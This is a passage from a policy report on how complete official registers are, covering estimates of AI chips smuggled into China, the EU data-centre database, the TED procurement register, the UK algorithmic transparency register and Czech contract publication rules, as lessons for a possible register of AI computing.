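Several groups have estimated how many chips were smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that those smuggled through 2025 had the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

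Epoch AI estimates the figure in two ways. In the first, it adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounts them for allegations that may be false or shipments that never arrived, and scales up for undetected cases. The weak point is the detection rate, for which Epoch AI assumes a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 300,000 H100-equivalents had been detected and all had reached China, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent. After the discounts, this method gives a median of 530,000.

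The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers inside China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each handles a year, which could be anywhere from 204 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median is 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, which is mildly reassuring. But they are less independent than they look, because they use some of the same cases and the second borrows its method from an earlier estimate by CNAS. Capture-recapture has the same problem when its lists share sources. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, built on that figure to reach a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents.

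The 3.2-billion-dollar gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics on servers would equal about 100,000 chips at the price implied by the largest American indictment, which concerns roughly 80,000 chips worth 2.5 billion dollars. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found far less when it searched for individual shipments. It identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth 13.4 million dollars in total. It counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

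The newest allegation is much larger. The Information, a technology news site, alleged that a network including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least 7.5 billion dollars, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, this one network moved more chips than all the allegations in Epoch AI's database covered in April 2026, though the two counts overlap. That would make a detection rate well below 25 per cent more plausible for that date.

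An authority should therefore be careful about using any of these figures to correct its stock balance. The estimates show that undeclared re-exports can be large, and they would justify inspections. But the top of the range is more than five times the bottom, so an official cannot use it to determine whether 18,000 missing chips are in China.

### What public datasets cover

Epoch AI also maintains public datasets of the world's AI chips. It aims to cover the world total, but it does not identify every owner. For its dataset of chip owners, it starts from estimated sales, based on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and lists chips it cannot assign to a named owner under "Other". Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

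The remaining 29 per cent is less certain. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded a correction to the "Other" category, which had wrongly included Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. That was equal to about a sixth of the computing that the five companies do not own.

The dataset records who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. A training run on rented chips would therefore appear under the cloud company's name, if at all. A separate dataset, based on customs and production figures, estimates that 72 per cent of the computing installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Errors in product codes and false declarations in the customs data also affect these estimates.

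Coverage of individual sites is less complete, especially in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems. They leave China out of their chart of planned clusters.

Researchers have tried to check China's total computing by estimating how much its AI industry needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents this way, compared with 2.7 million from a colleague's count of chip supply, which included Western cloud services. Its author concedes that the demand estimate involves much more guesswork. Epoch AI says that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about a third of China's computing, which implies a total closer to 2 million, excluding chips rented abroad. The gap between that total and the other two is roughly as large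 as the whole estimate of smuggling.

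## What the EU's data-centre database shows

The EU already runs a compulsory central register of data centres. Among registers that have been checked for missing records, it is the closest precedent for a compute register. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to file a form every year. IT power means the combined rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling. Fifty of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers draw up to 510 kilowatts, so a site with 400 of those chips has to file. That is about half the number at which the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence.

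Operators file through their country's national system if it has one, and otherwise directly with the Commission. The form covers the data centre's name, owner, operator and municipality, its energy and water use over the previous calendar year, and its server and storage capacity, but not who the customers are or what they ran. According to the consultants who reviewed the scheme, the server-capacity figure may also be too vague to capture the performance of servers built around AI chips. The database can therefore show whether operators file when legally required, but not whether a register could identify the people using the computing.

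### The first round

The first reporting deadline was 15 September 2024, for data about 2023. For the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (July 2025), the accountancy firm EY and the research institutes AIT and Borderstep counted 770 data centres in the database and estimated that the EU had 2,199. The database therefore covered an estimated 35 per cent of data centres by number.

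| Country | Estimated data centres | Filed | Share | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 121 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 131 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 107 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 155 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 123 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 105 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 96 |
| Six countries with none | 173 | 0 | 0% | 173 |
| The other 14 | 545 | 127 | 23% | 418 |
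| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 1,429 |

The six countries with none are Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Estonia sent figures for three data centres, but they were ranges instead of exact numbers and the study team left them out.

These six countries explain little of the shortfall, because coverage would have risen only to 43 per cent if every data centre in them had filed. More than half of the missing records belong to six larger markets (Italy, France, Spain, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland), where at least some operators knew how to file. Germany supplied 44 per cent of all the records, and without it, EU coverage would fall to 25 per cent.

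### Why records were missing

Governments are partly to blame. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it. The study's figures date from 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, and new data was still arriving that month, so coverage at the deadline must have been lower than 35 per cent.

Operators also had trouble with the software, especially when they uploaded many sites at once. In a poll at one of the study team's workshops, 75 per cent of the 71 respondents rated the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult. Another concern was that, in national systems that accept both bulk uploads and individual forms, one could overwrite the other. A register can therefore lose a record that an operator filed, and some of these systems kept no history of changes that would reveal the loss.

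The study team also points to colocation, where tenants own the servers and may hold the data about them under confidentiality clauses. This explains blank fields better than it explains missing forms. In the first round, operators that could not measure their energy or water use for technical reasons could leave those fields empty and say why. Colocation operators could estimate server capacity, state what share of the floor area the estimate covered, and collect their tenants' figures anonymously. Even a colocation operator that knew nothing about the servers could have filed a form with the building's name, owner and floor area. Many colocation operators did file, and their sites make up 54 per cent of the filers. A register of computing use would be much harder for them to comply with, because their tenants would hold most of the data the authority wanted.

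The most basic problem was that no EU-wide register of operators existed, and no country could tell the study team how many data centres it had. The Commission sent reminders and relied on industry associations to pass on its invitations, so an operator that belonged to no association and had never contacted an official would not have received an invitation.

### What the 35 per cent measures

No official count of data centres existed, so the study team compiled its own. It started from Data Center Map, a directory whose listings come mainly from operators, and added other sources and figures from national associations. The total of 2,199 includes data centres of every size, but only those of at least 500 kilowatts have to file.

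The 770 filers also include sites below 500 kilowatts, because Germany's own law sets the threshold at 300 kilowatts and some operators elsewhere filed voluntarily. One of the study's tables lists 608 filers above 500 kilowatts. Another, which sorts filers by size, lists 597 above that level, 101 below it and 72 with no size given. The tables differ for eight countries, and some of the differences cancel out in the totals. For example, the first table lists all seven Swedish filers as above 500 kilowatts, though only four gave their installed power. For the Netherlands, the first table lists 39 sites above 500 kilowatts and the second lists 44.

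The study's conclusion that about 35 per cent of "eligible" data centres took part does not follow from its figures. Nobody knows how many data centres were large enough to have to file. The table below gives the participation rate under four assumptions about that number, using the higher count of 608 filers. Using 597 instead lowers each rate by a percentage point or less.

| Assumption | Sites that had to file | Coverage |
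|---|---|---|
| Half of the 2,199 are above 500 kW | 1,100 | 55% |
| The same share as among filers (79%) | 1,736 | 35% |
| All of them are | 2,199 | 28% |
| All of them are, and the sources missed another 500 | 2,699 | 23% |

The second row gives 35 per cent because it assumes that filers and non-filers have the same mix of sizes. Non-filers are probably smaller on average, because small operators have fewer staff to deal with reporting and many are exempt. That would raise coverage towards the first row's figure. But Data Center Map probably omits many company-owned sites, which make up 29 per cent of the filers, and that would lower coverage. A bank that runs its servers only for itself, for example, has no reason to advertise them to customers.

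Some filers did not give their size, which adds to the uncertainty, most of all in the Netherlands. Of the 85 Dutch filers in the first round, 44 were above the reporting threshold, 10 were below it and 31 gave no size. If all 192 Dutch data centres in the study team's estimate had to file, between 23 per cent (44 of 192) and 39 per cent (75 of 192) did. If only half had to, between 46 and 78 per cent did. For the EU as a whole, the study's figures are consistent with coverage of anywhere from under a quarter to over a half.

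Germany's figure also depends on the source used for the total number of data centres. The study's second estimate, from the commercial directory Cloudscene, is 529 German data centres. The 335 filers are 63 per cent of that total, instead of 73 per cent. The 262 filers above 500 kilowatts are 50 per cent of it.

The study team's data cannot settle the question. The Commission gave the team anonymised records that located each site only by country, so it could not check which filers appeared in the Data Center Map directory. Instead, it divided the number of sites that filed by the number in the directory. A company-owned site that filed but was missing from the directory was counted in the first number but not the second. With names, the team could have matched the two lists and estimated how many sites were on neither. The Commission has the name, owner and municipality of every filer,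 and each government has them for its own country, so either could still do this.

### Full forms and missing forms

The forms that were filed were mostly complete. In the study, an EU average of 96.9 per cent of filers gave a valid figure for total energy use, and 73.2 per cent did so for the temperature of waste heat. These percentages exclude data centres that did not file. The team could compare total energy use with the energy used by IT equipment for 681 data centres, which is 88 per cent of the filers but only 31 per cent of the estimated 2,199 data centres.

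The average completeness figures for each field match the unweighted mean of 20 national percentages, so Malta's single filer counts as much as Germany's 335. Weighting each country by its number of filers gives about 96 per cent for energy and 81 per cent for waste-heat temperature. The national breakdown omits the Netherlands, where many filers left out their installed power.

Valid entries can still contain errors. The study team tested whether filers' figures were plausible and rated 76.8 per cent of filers reliable. Some of these must have failed at least one test, since only 68.7 per cent of filers passed the one that compared energy use with installed power. The installed power figures are a particular problem. The study's average of about 17 megawatts per site would imply 13 gigawatts across 770 sites, but its reported total is 3.7 gigawatts. A few entries in the wrong unit could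 produce such a gap, and would also make any weighting of coverage by capacity unreliable.

### Later rounds

Operators had to file again by May 2025, for 2024, and by May 2026, for 2025. The Dutch results for 2024 came out first. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), from a research firm that specialises in data centres, counts 104 Dutch filers, 24 more than the year before. It sets them against three outside counts:

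| Source of the total | Dutch data centres | Coverage with 104 filers |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Data Center Association | 184 | 57% |
| Data Center Map | 194 | 54% |
| Cloudscene | 289 | 36% |

Coverage is 21 points lower when measured against the last directory than against the first. The 24 extra filers raised it by at most 13 points, so an official could hide a year of progress, or falsely show one, by changing directories.

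The Dutch forms also had more gaps than the first-round averages would suggest. Uptime Institute found that 27 per cent of the filers, with 48 per cent of the reported floor space, gave no figures for total and IT energy. These sites were on average about two and a half times as large as those that gave figures. With similar gaps, a register of computing would lack data on the sites an authority most wants to know about.

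Coverage across the EU seems to have barely changed. Bug's *Američke tehnološke tvrtke lobiranjem izborile tajnost emisija podatkovnih centara u EU-u*, a Croatian report on an investigation published in April 2026, puts the share of relevant data centres that file at 36 per cent. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that Ireland had missed the first two rounds, but the first-round figures include 18 Irish sites, so some operators there presumably filed directly with the Commission.

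The Commission's totals can also be used to measure coverage by electricity use. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that data centres in the database used 20.7 terawatt-hours in 2025. *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's estimate that all EU data centres used about 68 terawatt-hours in 2024 and will use 114 in 2030. Steady growth between those figures would put 2025 use at about 74 terawatt-hours, and the database would cover 28 per cent of it. The agency's total includes sites too small to have to file, so the database covers a higher, but unknown, share of the electricity used by sites that must file.

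Gaps in the register also distort its trends. Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers* reports that the Commission's electricity total rose by 26 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and its water total by 52 per cent. The agency's forecast implies that electricity use grows by only about 9 per cent a year. Unless the filers grew much faster than the rest of the industry, most of the increase came from new filers or more complete forms. An authority that tracked AI computing through an incomplete register could mistake better reporting for a surge in use.

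### The dispute over secrecy

The public can see only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. Article 5 of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each data centre's figures confidential. It also classes these figures as commercially sensitive under EU laws on access to documents and environmental information, which gives officials grounds to refuse requests for them.

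The confidentiality clause came from the industry. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) compared the drafts in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll*. The first draft, from December 2023, said only that the data would be published in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, a technology lobby group, proposed the same article making individual figures confidential, and the Commission's final text in March followed it almost word for word. In early 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them of their duty to keep these figures confidential.

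Ten legal scholars told the investigators that the clause may breach the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters at Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, tested the clause by asking all 27 governments for the full set of indicators and the Commission for a sample. They describe meeting a "wall of silence". In September 2026 the newsroom complained to the committee that oversees the convention. The committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible.

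The effect of secrecy on completeness is less clear than either side suggests. Operators may file more readily if competitors cannot see their figures. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round, which gives this argument some support. But the confidentiality clause was already in force, so it did not remove the worry. The Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state and gained filers in the second round, but one country over one year cannot show that openness caused the increase.

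Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the register against their own lists. A rating scheme that the Commission proposed on 21 September 2026 might change this. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) reports that the database would automatically give each data centre a label grading its energy and water efficiency from A to G. The proposal first had to pass a two-month scrutiny period in the European Parliament and the Council. Industry groups are wary of further regulation, and DIGITALEUROPE (2026) has called binding performance standards premature and potentially harmful.

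Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the labels replace actual consumption with ratios. A huge site and a small one can earn the same grade, so nobody could add up the labels to get a country's electricity use. Labels could still show who has filed, provided that they name the site. If a data centre that must report had no label, it either had not filed or had submitted a form too incomplete to grade. Researchers could match the labelled sites with planning records or a directory and estimate coverage without the Commission's help. The first labels are due in 2027.

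## Missing and unidentified records in public procurement registers

Public procurement registers list what government bodies buy, from whom and for how much. Outsiders can usually read the individual records, so auditors and researchers have been able to measure the kinds of gaps that confidentiality hides in the data-centre database. Each procurement record also has to name the other party to the deal, as a record in a register of computing customers would.

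The EU's register is Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), which the EU's Publications Office runs. Since 2016 anyone has been able to download its notices.

### What buyers have to publish

Public bodies must publish on TED every call for tenders and every contract award above a set value. The European Court of Auditors' *Public procurement in the EU* (2023) gives the main thresholds from January 2022 as 140,000 euros for central government contracts, 215,000 for local and regional ones, 750,000 for social services and 5.382 million for building works. National rules apply below these values, but buyers may still publish smaller contracts on TED.

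A competitive purchase should leave two records. The buyer first publishes a contract notice, which invites bids. After choosing a bid and signing the contract, it publishes a contract award notice, which should name the winner and the price. If the buyer negotiates with a company without a call for bids, only the award notice appears. Deliveries, invoices and payments come later, so TED records agreements rather than spending.

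Contracts also change after signing. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2014/23/EU on Concessions, Directive 2014/24/EU on Public Procurement* (2025) cites research that found changes to about 11 per cent of contracts, and reports that only some countries disclose such changes. A register of computing would have the same gap if a provider declared a rental of 1,000 chips in January and filed nothing when the customer increased it to 10,000 in March.

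Most public procurement spending is not published on TED. The Commission puts the published share at about a quarter of total value. *Strengthening transparency, capacities, and integrity through EU Public Procurement Directives* (2025), by the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that campaigns for open contract data, puts it at about 30 per cent. The Court's figures, roughly 800 billion euros of notices in 2020 against some 2 trillion of spending a year, imply 40 per cent. Part of the difficulty is the denominator, since the Commission warns that its spending total excludes utility companies, whose contracts do appear on TED.

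About 250,000 public authorities in the EU buy goods and services, but on average only 44,000 a year published award notices on TED between 2018 and 2023. Most of the others are probably small bodies that signed no contracts above the thresholds. This cannot be confirmed from TED, because buyers do not file a return when they have no contracts to report.

Germany's low publication rate is hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Access to public procurement (Germany)* reports that the contracts advertised on TED in 2024 were worth 1.8 per cent of German GDP, against 5.8 per cent in a mid-ranking EU country. If German public bodies spend about 15 per cent of GDP on procurement, the EU average, they advertised roughly an eighth of that spending on TED. Germany may have many small buyers whose contracts stay under the thresholds. But the rate is calculated from contract values, so the many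 blank price fields in German notices could also lower it.

### Awards without a call, companies without a number

The Commission's Public Procurement Data Space (PPDS) is a portal that combines TED with some national records. It measures the share of contracts awarded after a call for tenders where the buyer does not give the contract notice number, the share of contracts without the supplier's registration number, and the share of procedures without the buyer's. The European Court of Auditors' *Open data annex* (2023) describes yearly files for each country that cover much the same gaps.

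A missing notice number can have two different causes. Suppose 100 contracts follow a call and eight of the award notices give no number. In six cases the buyer published the call but left the field blank, and a researcher could restore the link from the buyer's name, the subject and the dates. In the other two the buyer never published the call, so other companies had no chance to bid. The indicator is 8 per cent, which does not separate the six clerical errors from the two serious failures. It excludes direct awards, which have no call to cite. In 2024 direct awards made up 5 per cent of procedures in a mid-ranking EU country and 7 per cent in Germany.

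The PPDS indicators do not cover contract notices that have no later award notice. Buyers published 265,972 contract notices in 2022, while award notices averaged about 198,000 a year between 2018 and 2023. Buyers cancel some procedures and take many months over others, and the two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them is not a count of missing awards. To count those, an authority would have to follow each contract notice for a year or two and then write to the buyers that had reported neither an award nor a cancellation. The 2024 American proposal would have needed the same follow-up, because companies would have declared training runs they were only planning.

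The Court found that the national registration number was missing from over 86 per cent of procedures in TED between 2011 and 2021, and the estimated value of the award from over 63 per cent. The law did not require buyers to fill in either field. The other fields the Court lists as most affected, including the award value, the number of offers and the winner's name and address, were missing in about 10 to 35 per cent of cases. Most buyers therefore named the winner, but few gave the number that would have identified the company.

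The Court also reports that values were missing in around 30 per cent of contracts, down considerably since 2011 but hardly changed since 2017. The registration number alone was missing far more often, so this figure cannot be the share of contracts with at least one blank field. It is better read as a rough trend than as a measure of how many records are usable.

### Why the entries go wrong

Buyers alone are responsible for what they enter, and nobody at the EU level can check it against the contract. Vernardos and Kumar, in *TED Data Quality Auditing and Improvement Solution*, report that the Publications Office's team repairing the data had no access to the people who supply it and no feasible way of verifying it. The European Commission (2023), replying to the Court, said that its monitoring relies on tools such as the duty to report calls and awards in TED. Calls and awards missing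 from TED are therefore likely to be missing from the monitoring too.

Europe also has no common identifier for companies. The Court suggests the value-added tax number, the customs number that importers and exporters use, or the EU's electronic identity scheme, but notes that governments have not agreed on any of them. Without a common identifier, buyers cannot easily add up what a supplier has won elsewhere, and nobody can tell from TED whether a local supplier belongs to a foreign group. The Court reports that companies based in another member state win about 5 per cent of awards directly, but it cannot tell how many more they win through subsidiaries.

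National systems could fill in some of the missing information automatically, but few do. The Commission's evaluation cites a survey in which 18 member states had connected their electronic procurement systems to other government systems, eight of them to tax registries and only one to a database of beneficial owners.

When a record has no identification number, the organisation has to be matched by name, and names vary. TED's own dashboard merges "Publications Office of the European Union (OP)" with the same name without the abbreviation, but does not match either to "OP — Publications Office". The EU's publisher therefore appears under two identities in its own register, and a construction firm with branches in six countries is unlikely to appear under only one. The dashboard uses codes for names it cannot repair, including separate codes for fields that contain several names, fields that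 contain "N/A" and withheld names.

Some buyers type a placeholder because the form will not accept a blank, or because they don't know the figure. The Court found contracts for nursery toys and library books with a listed value of 9,999,999,999.99 euros. Vernardos and Kumar show a dummy value of more than 9 trillion, and a notice in which the buyer and the contractor are the same organisation. The TED dashboard treats values of 2 euros or less, values of 20 billion or more, and strings of nines as invalid. A test that only checks whether a field is empty would count such entries as complete, as it would if a cloud provider typed 9,999 as a placeholder for its number of chips.

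Records of framework agreements are incomplete even when every field is valid. In a framework, a buyer signs up several suppliers and orders from them later. The Commission says frameworks now account for a third of contract value. Because the notices do not show how much each supplier received, the dashboard divides the total equally among them. In a 30-million-euro framework with three suppliers, the dashboard credits each with 10 million, even if one of them delivered 28 million of the work. A shared computing cluster would have the same problem if its operator declared four customers and a single total for their computing use.

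The Publications Office uses data already in TED to fill in missing details, link calls to awards, and mark duplicates. In one notice the buyer entered 1 euro as the contract value, and the dashboard replaces it with 189,749 euros, the total given elsewhere in the notice. If the notices contain no alternative, the dashboard sets the value to zero. The Publications Office says it cannot guarantee these substitutes. The repairs make the register more useful, but they make it look more complete than the original filings were. The dashboard shows the repaired data by default, so anyone measuring how well buyers comply has to switch to the raw data.

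### Matching winners to company records

With few registration numbers to go on, a researcher can look up the winners in a commercial database of companies. Fritzsche, Westermann and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust Open Government Data in Public Procurement?*, took TED notices from November 2023 to January 2025 and combined them with Orbis, a database of firms that the ratings company Moody's sells. They downloaded 1.7 million notices, of which 939,165 were unique. Of those, 259,487 notices gave information on a winner, and together they listed 496,445 winners. Orbis supplied validation and location details for 471,303 entities. If all of those are entries in the list of winners, as the numbers suggest, the match rate is:

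471,303 ÷ 496,445 ≈ 95%

The list contains 209,464 different winners, and many of them appear more than once. The 95 per cent match rate counts entries, so it may overstate the share of companies matched. At worst, each of the 25,142 unmatched entries belongs to a different company, and 12 per cent of the distinct winners have no match. The number of distinct winners is also doubtful, because a firm may be counted twice if buyers spell its name in two ways. The three-page paper gives no error rate for the matches, so some entries could be matched to the wrong firm with a similar name.

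A match also identifies only a legal entity, which may be a shell company, so the identification rate of a computing register could be much lower than 95 per cent even if every account holder appeared in Orbis. Government suppliers are also easy to match, because they want the buyer to know who they are and pay them.

Another figure in the study invites a mistake. Fritzsche and colleagues report that only 27.6 per cent of notices disclose winner data, which sounds as if buyers hid the winner nearly three times out of four. But the 939,165 notices include calls for tenders, which cannot name a winner because nobody has won yet. An invented sample of 1,000 notices shows how much this matters:

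| Type of notice | Number |
|---|---|
| Calls for tenders | 600 |
| Award notices that name a winner | 280 |
| Notices that the buyer ended the procedure without an award | 60 |
| Award notices that should name a winner and do not | 60 |

Dividing the 280 by all 1,000 notices gives 28 per cent, close to the study's figure. But only 340 of the notices should name a winner, so the true rate is 280 ÷ 340, or 82 per cent.

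The share of TED award notices that name the winner is probably high as well. At the earlier average of 198,000 award notices a year, buyers would have published about 231,000 in the study's stated 14-month period. The researchers found winner data in 259,487 notices, more than that estimated total. This is a rough check because the volume of notices may have grown, but the result does not fit a register in which most award notices omit the winner.

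The study found that price data were much less complete in TED. Only 57 per cent of the 859,929 lots (the parts into which buyers divide their purchases) had a value above zero. In Germany the share was 27 per cent, or 45,675 of 171,807 lots. Dropping the lots without a value cut Germany's share of all lots from 20 to 9 per cent. A ranking of countries by procurement activity would therefore depend heavily on how often each country's buyers filled in the price. In a register of computing, a country whose operators left the chip count blank would likewise seem to have little computing.

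The prices that buyers entered added up to 216 trillion euros, about 85 times what the EU's public bodies spend in a year. Fritzsche and colleagues then kept only values between 4,544 euros and about 63.4 million, which reduced the total to 1.26 trillion, and judged this closer to expectations. However, they were comparing it with the whole procurement market, and TED covers only part of that. At the Commission's average of 616 billion euros of published awards a year, 14 months would come to about 720 billion. The cleaned total is still some 75 per cent higher, perhaps because it counts some contracts twice, once from the call and once from the award. The filter also removes genuine contracts above 63.4 million euros. A similar filter on a computing register would remove the largest genuine entries, which are the clusters an authority most needs to see.

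### Where TED stands in 2026

New electronic forms, known as eForms, have been compulsory on TED since October 2023, and the PPDS went live in September 2024, but neither has closed the gaps. According to the PPDS dashboard, as quoted by the Open Contracting Partnership, 49.8 per cent of TED data had quality issues in January 2025. This category is broad, and the records in it are not necessarily useless. The Commission's evaluation of October 2025 found that the rate of missing award criteria, the grounds on which a buyer chooses between bids, had risen from 8.4 to 34.1 per cent, and that over half of procedures lacked data on the weight given to price.

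The European Commission's *The EU Statistical Report for 2023-2024 on public procurement* (2026), prepared for the World Trade Organization, considers TED and the PPDS reliable on the number of contracts recorded but sees remaining problems with their values. This assessment covers the contracts in the register, not how many buyers failed to publish. The Commission replaces missing prices with the median of similar contracts in the same country if there are at least 30 of them. This works if the contracts with missing prices are typical. In the Dutch data-centre returns, the sites with blank energy figures were larger than the rest, so a median would have badly understated their energy use.

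A vague entry can also remove a real contract from the official total. Buyers classify each purchase with a product code. The Commission found that many PPDS codes ended in zeros, which means the buyer named only a broad category, and it now counts such contracts as outside the trade agreement the report covers. The share of contracts with no defined purchasing method rose from 0.76 per cent in 2023 to 3.60 per cent in 2024, when the PPDS became the report's only source. The change of source may explain the rise better than a change in buyers' habits, which is a reason for caution about trends that span a redesign of the form.

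The PPDS could eventually provide a fuller list than TED because it also includes contracts below the EU thresholds. In 2026 its national records came from three of the 27 member states (Austria, Germany and Finland) and from Norway. The Court noted in 2023 that sharing data through the portal would not be compulsory. In slides for a workshop on the portal, the European Union (2025) proposes tackling the errors by improving how buyers enter the data.

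In September 2026 the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the three existing procurement directives. Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, ‘Buy European’ criteria* (2026) reports that companies would register once on an EU-wide platform rather than for every tender. If buyers had to quote that registration in their award notices, TED would have a common identifier for companies. The proposal is still before the Parliament and the Council. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* reports that they aim to finish negotiations by the end of 2027. Commenting on an earlier draft, the Open Contracting Partnership's *A digital backbone for EU’s procurement vision* (2026) warned that much of the detail that would determine whether the system worked, including what counts as "publicly available", was still unwritten.

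### An American audit of the checks

US federal agencies are supposed to report on the quality of their own procurement data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined these reports in September 2025. According to Lyskawa (2025), in *GAO Says Agencies' Procurement Data Reports Are Lacking*, the office found that most agencies that reported procurement data in 2023 had either not completed a quality report or fallen short in some other way.

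Most agencies did not properly deliver the reports, which are one of the ways outsiders can learn how good the data is. This does not show that contracts were missing from the federal records, because an agency can keep good data and neglect the paperwork about it. If an authority asked cloud providers to certify their own declarations, it would have to keep a separate count of the certificates and follow up missing ones as it would missing declarations.

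### The UK's register of government algorithms

The United Kingdom has a compulsory register closer in subject to AI than any list of contracts. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which dates from 2022, public bodies publish a record of each algorithmic tool they use in decisions that affect people. Each record covers how the tool contributes to decisions, how people oversee it, its technical details and its risks. In *Public Sector*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Murray (2025) says that all government departments and arm's-length bodies (public agencies that ministers do not run directly) have had to comply since February 2024.

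Ministers announced the duty before they had settled which organisations and tools it covered. The UK government set these out ten months later, on 17 December 2024, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). By the end of November 2025, 21 months after the duty began, Murray reported "over 36" records. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

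The register has grown quickly from a low base, but its coverage can't be calculated because the number of tools that should be in it is unknown. The 73 bodies have published fewer than two records each on average.

A public body can comply with the rules without publishing a record. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* requires organisations to publish a record "or show how you plan to publish" one. *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026) described the register as still in a phased mandatory rollout in February 2026. The duty applies only to tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, with exemptions for reasons such as national security. An outsider who finds a tool missing therefore cannot tell whether its owner broke the rule, filed a plan, had an exemption or decided that the tool's influence was not significant.

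Contract records can help researchers find tools missing from a register. A department that buys a tool from a company often publishes a notice of the purchase, whether or not it registers the tool. Suppose a researcher finds 50 notices for algorithmic tools and asks the departments about each one. Twenty of the tools are outside the duty to register, and 12 of the other 30 are in the register, so coverage among purchased tools is 40 per cent. The notices would also identify the 18 missing tools and their buyers and suppliers, so officials could follow up on each one. This method would miss tools that civil servants built themselves and AI features inside ordinary office software.

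Since early 2025, the guidance on approval for departments' digital spending has required compliance with the ATRS, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). This gives departments a reason to register what they buy. It also makes purchases that go through spending approval more likely to be in the register than tools built in-house, so checking the register against contracts would overstate how complete it is as a whole.

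In March 2026 the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reported an official evaluation of how much the published records improve public understanding of and trust in the government's tools. The evaluation worked from published records, so it could not have counted the tools that have none.

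## Rules that make providers file, and their costs

In Slovakia and Czechia, many of the contracts that public bodies sign have no legal effect until they are published. Slovakia adopted the rule in January 2011, and Czechia passed its own version in 2015. The rule gives buyers and suppliers a reason to file, whereas most other reforms of procurement registers improve the records that buyers already file.

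### No publication, no contract

The Czech rule relies on both parties' interest in publishing. *Shedding Light on Public Contracts* (Bouda, Fadrný and Chatrná, 2016) explains that either the public body or its supplier may upload the contract, and that neither may start work until it is online. If nobody publishes the contract within three months of signing, it is void from the start. Both sides must then return whatever they have received, according to *Dva roky s registrem smluv* (Karlický, Kraus and Hořejš, 2018), a review of the register's first two years. The register law sets no fine for failing to publish, according to the official guidance, Digitální a informační agentura's *Metodický návod k aplikaci zákona o registru smluv*.

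The Czech Senate wanted fines instead. Bouda and colleagues objected that the state would be fining itself, that it might not impose fines at all, and that ordinary enforcement was already weak. In the year to April 2013, Czech regions did not publish about 25 per cent of their procurement contracts, although procurement law required it. In November 2015 the lower house overruled the Senate and kept the rule.

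The best before-and-after evidence concerns small purchases. By July 2018 the register held 1.4 million contracts, and Karlický and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent were worth between 50,000 and 1 million koruna (about 1,850 to 37,000 euros). The law therefore added at least 840,000 records of a kind that outsiders previously had no systematic way to see.

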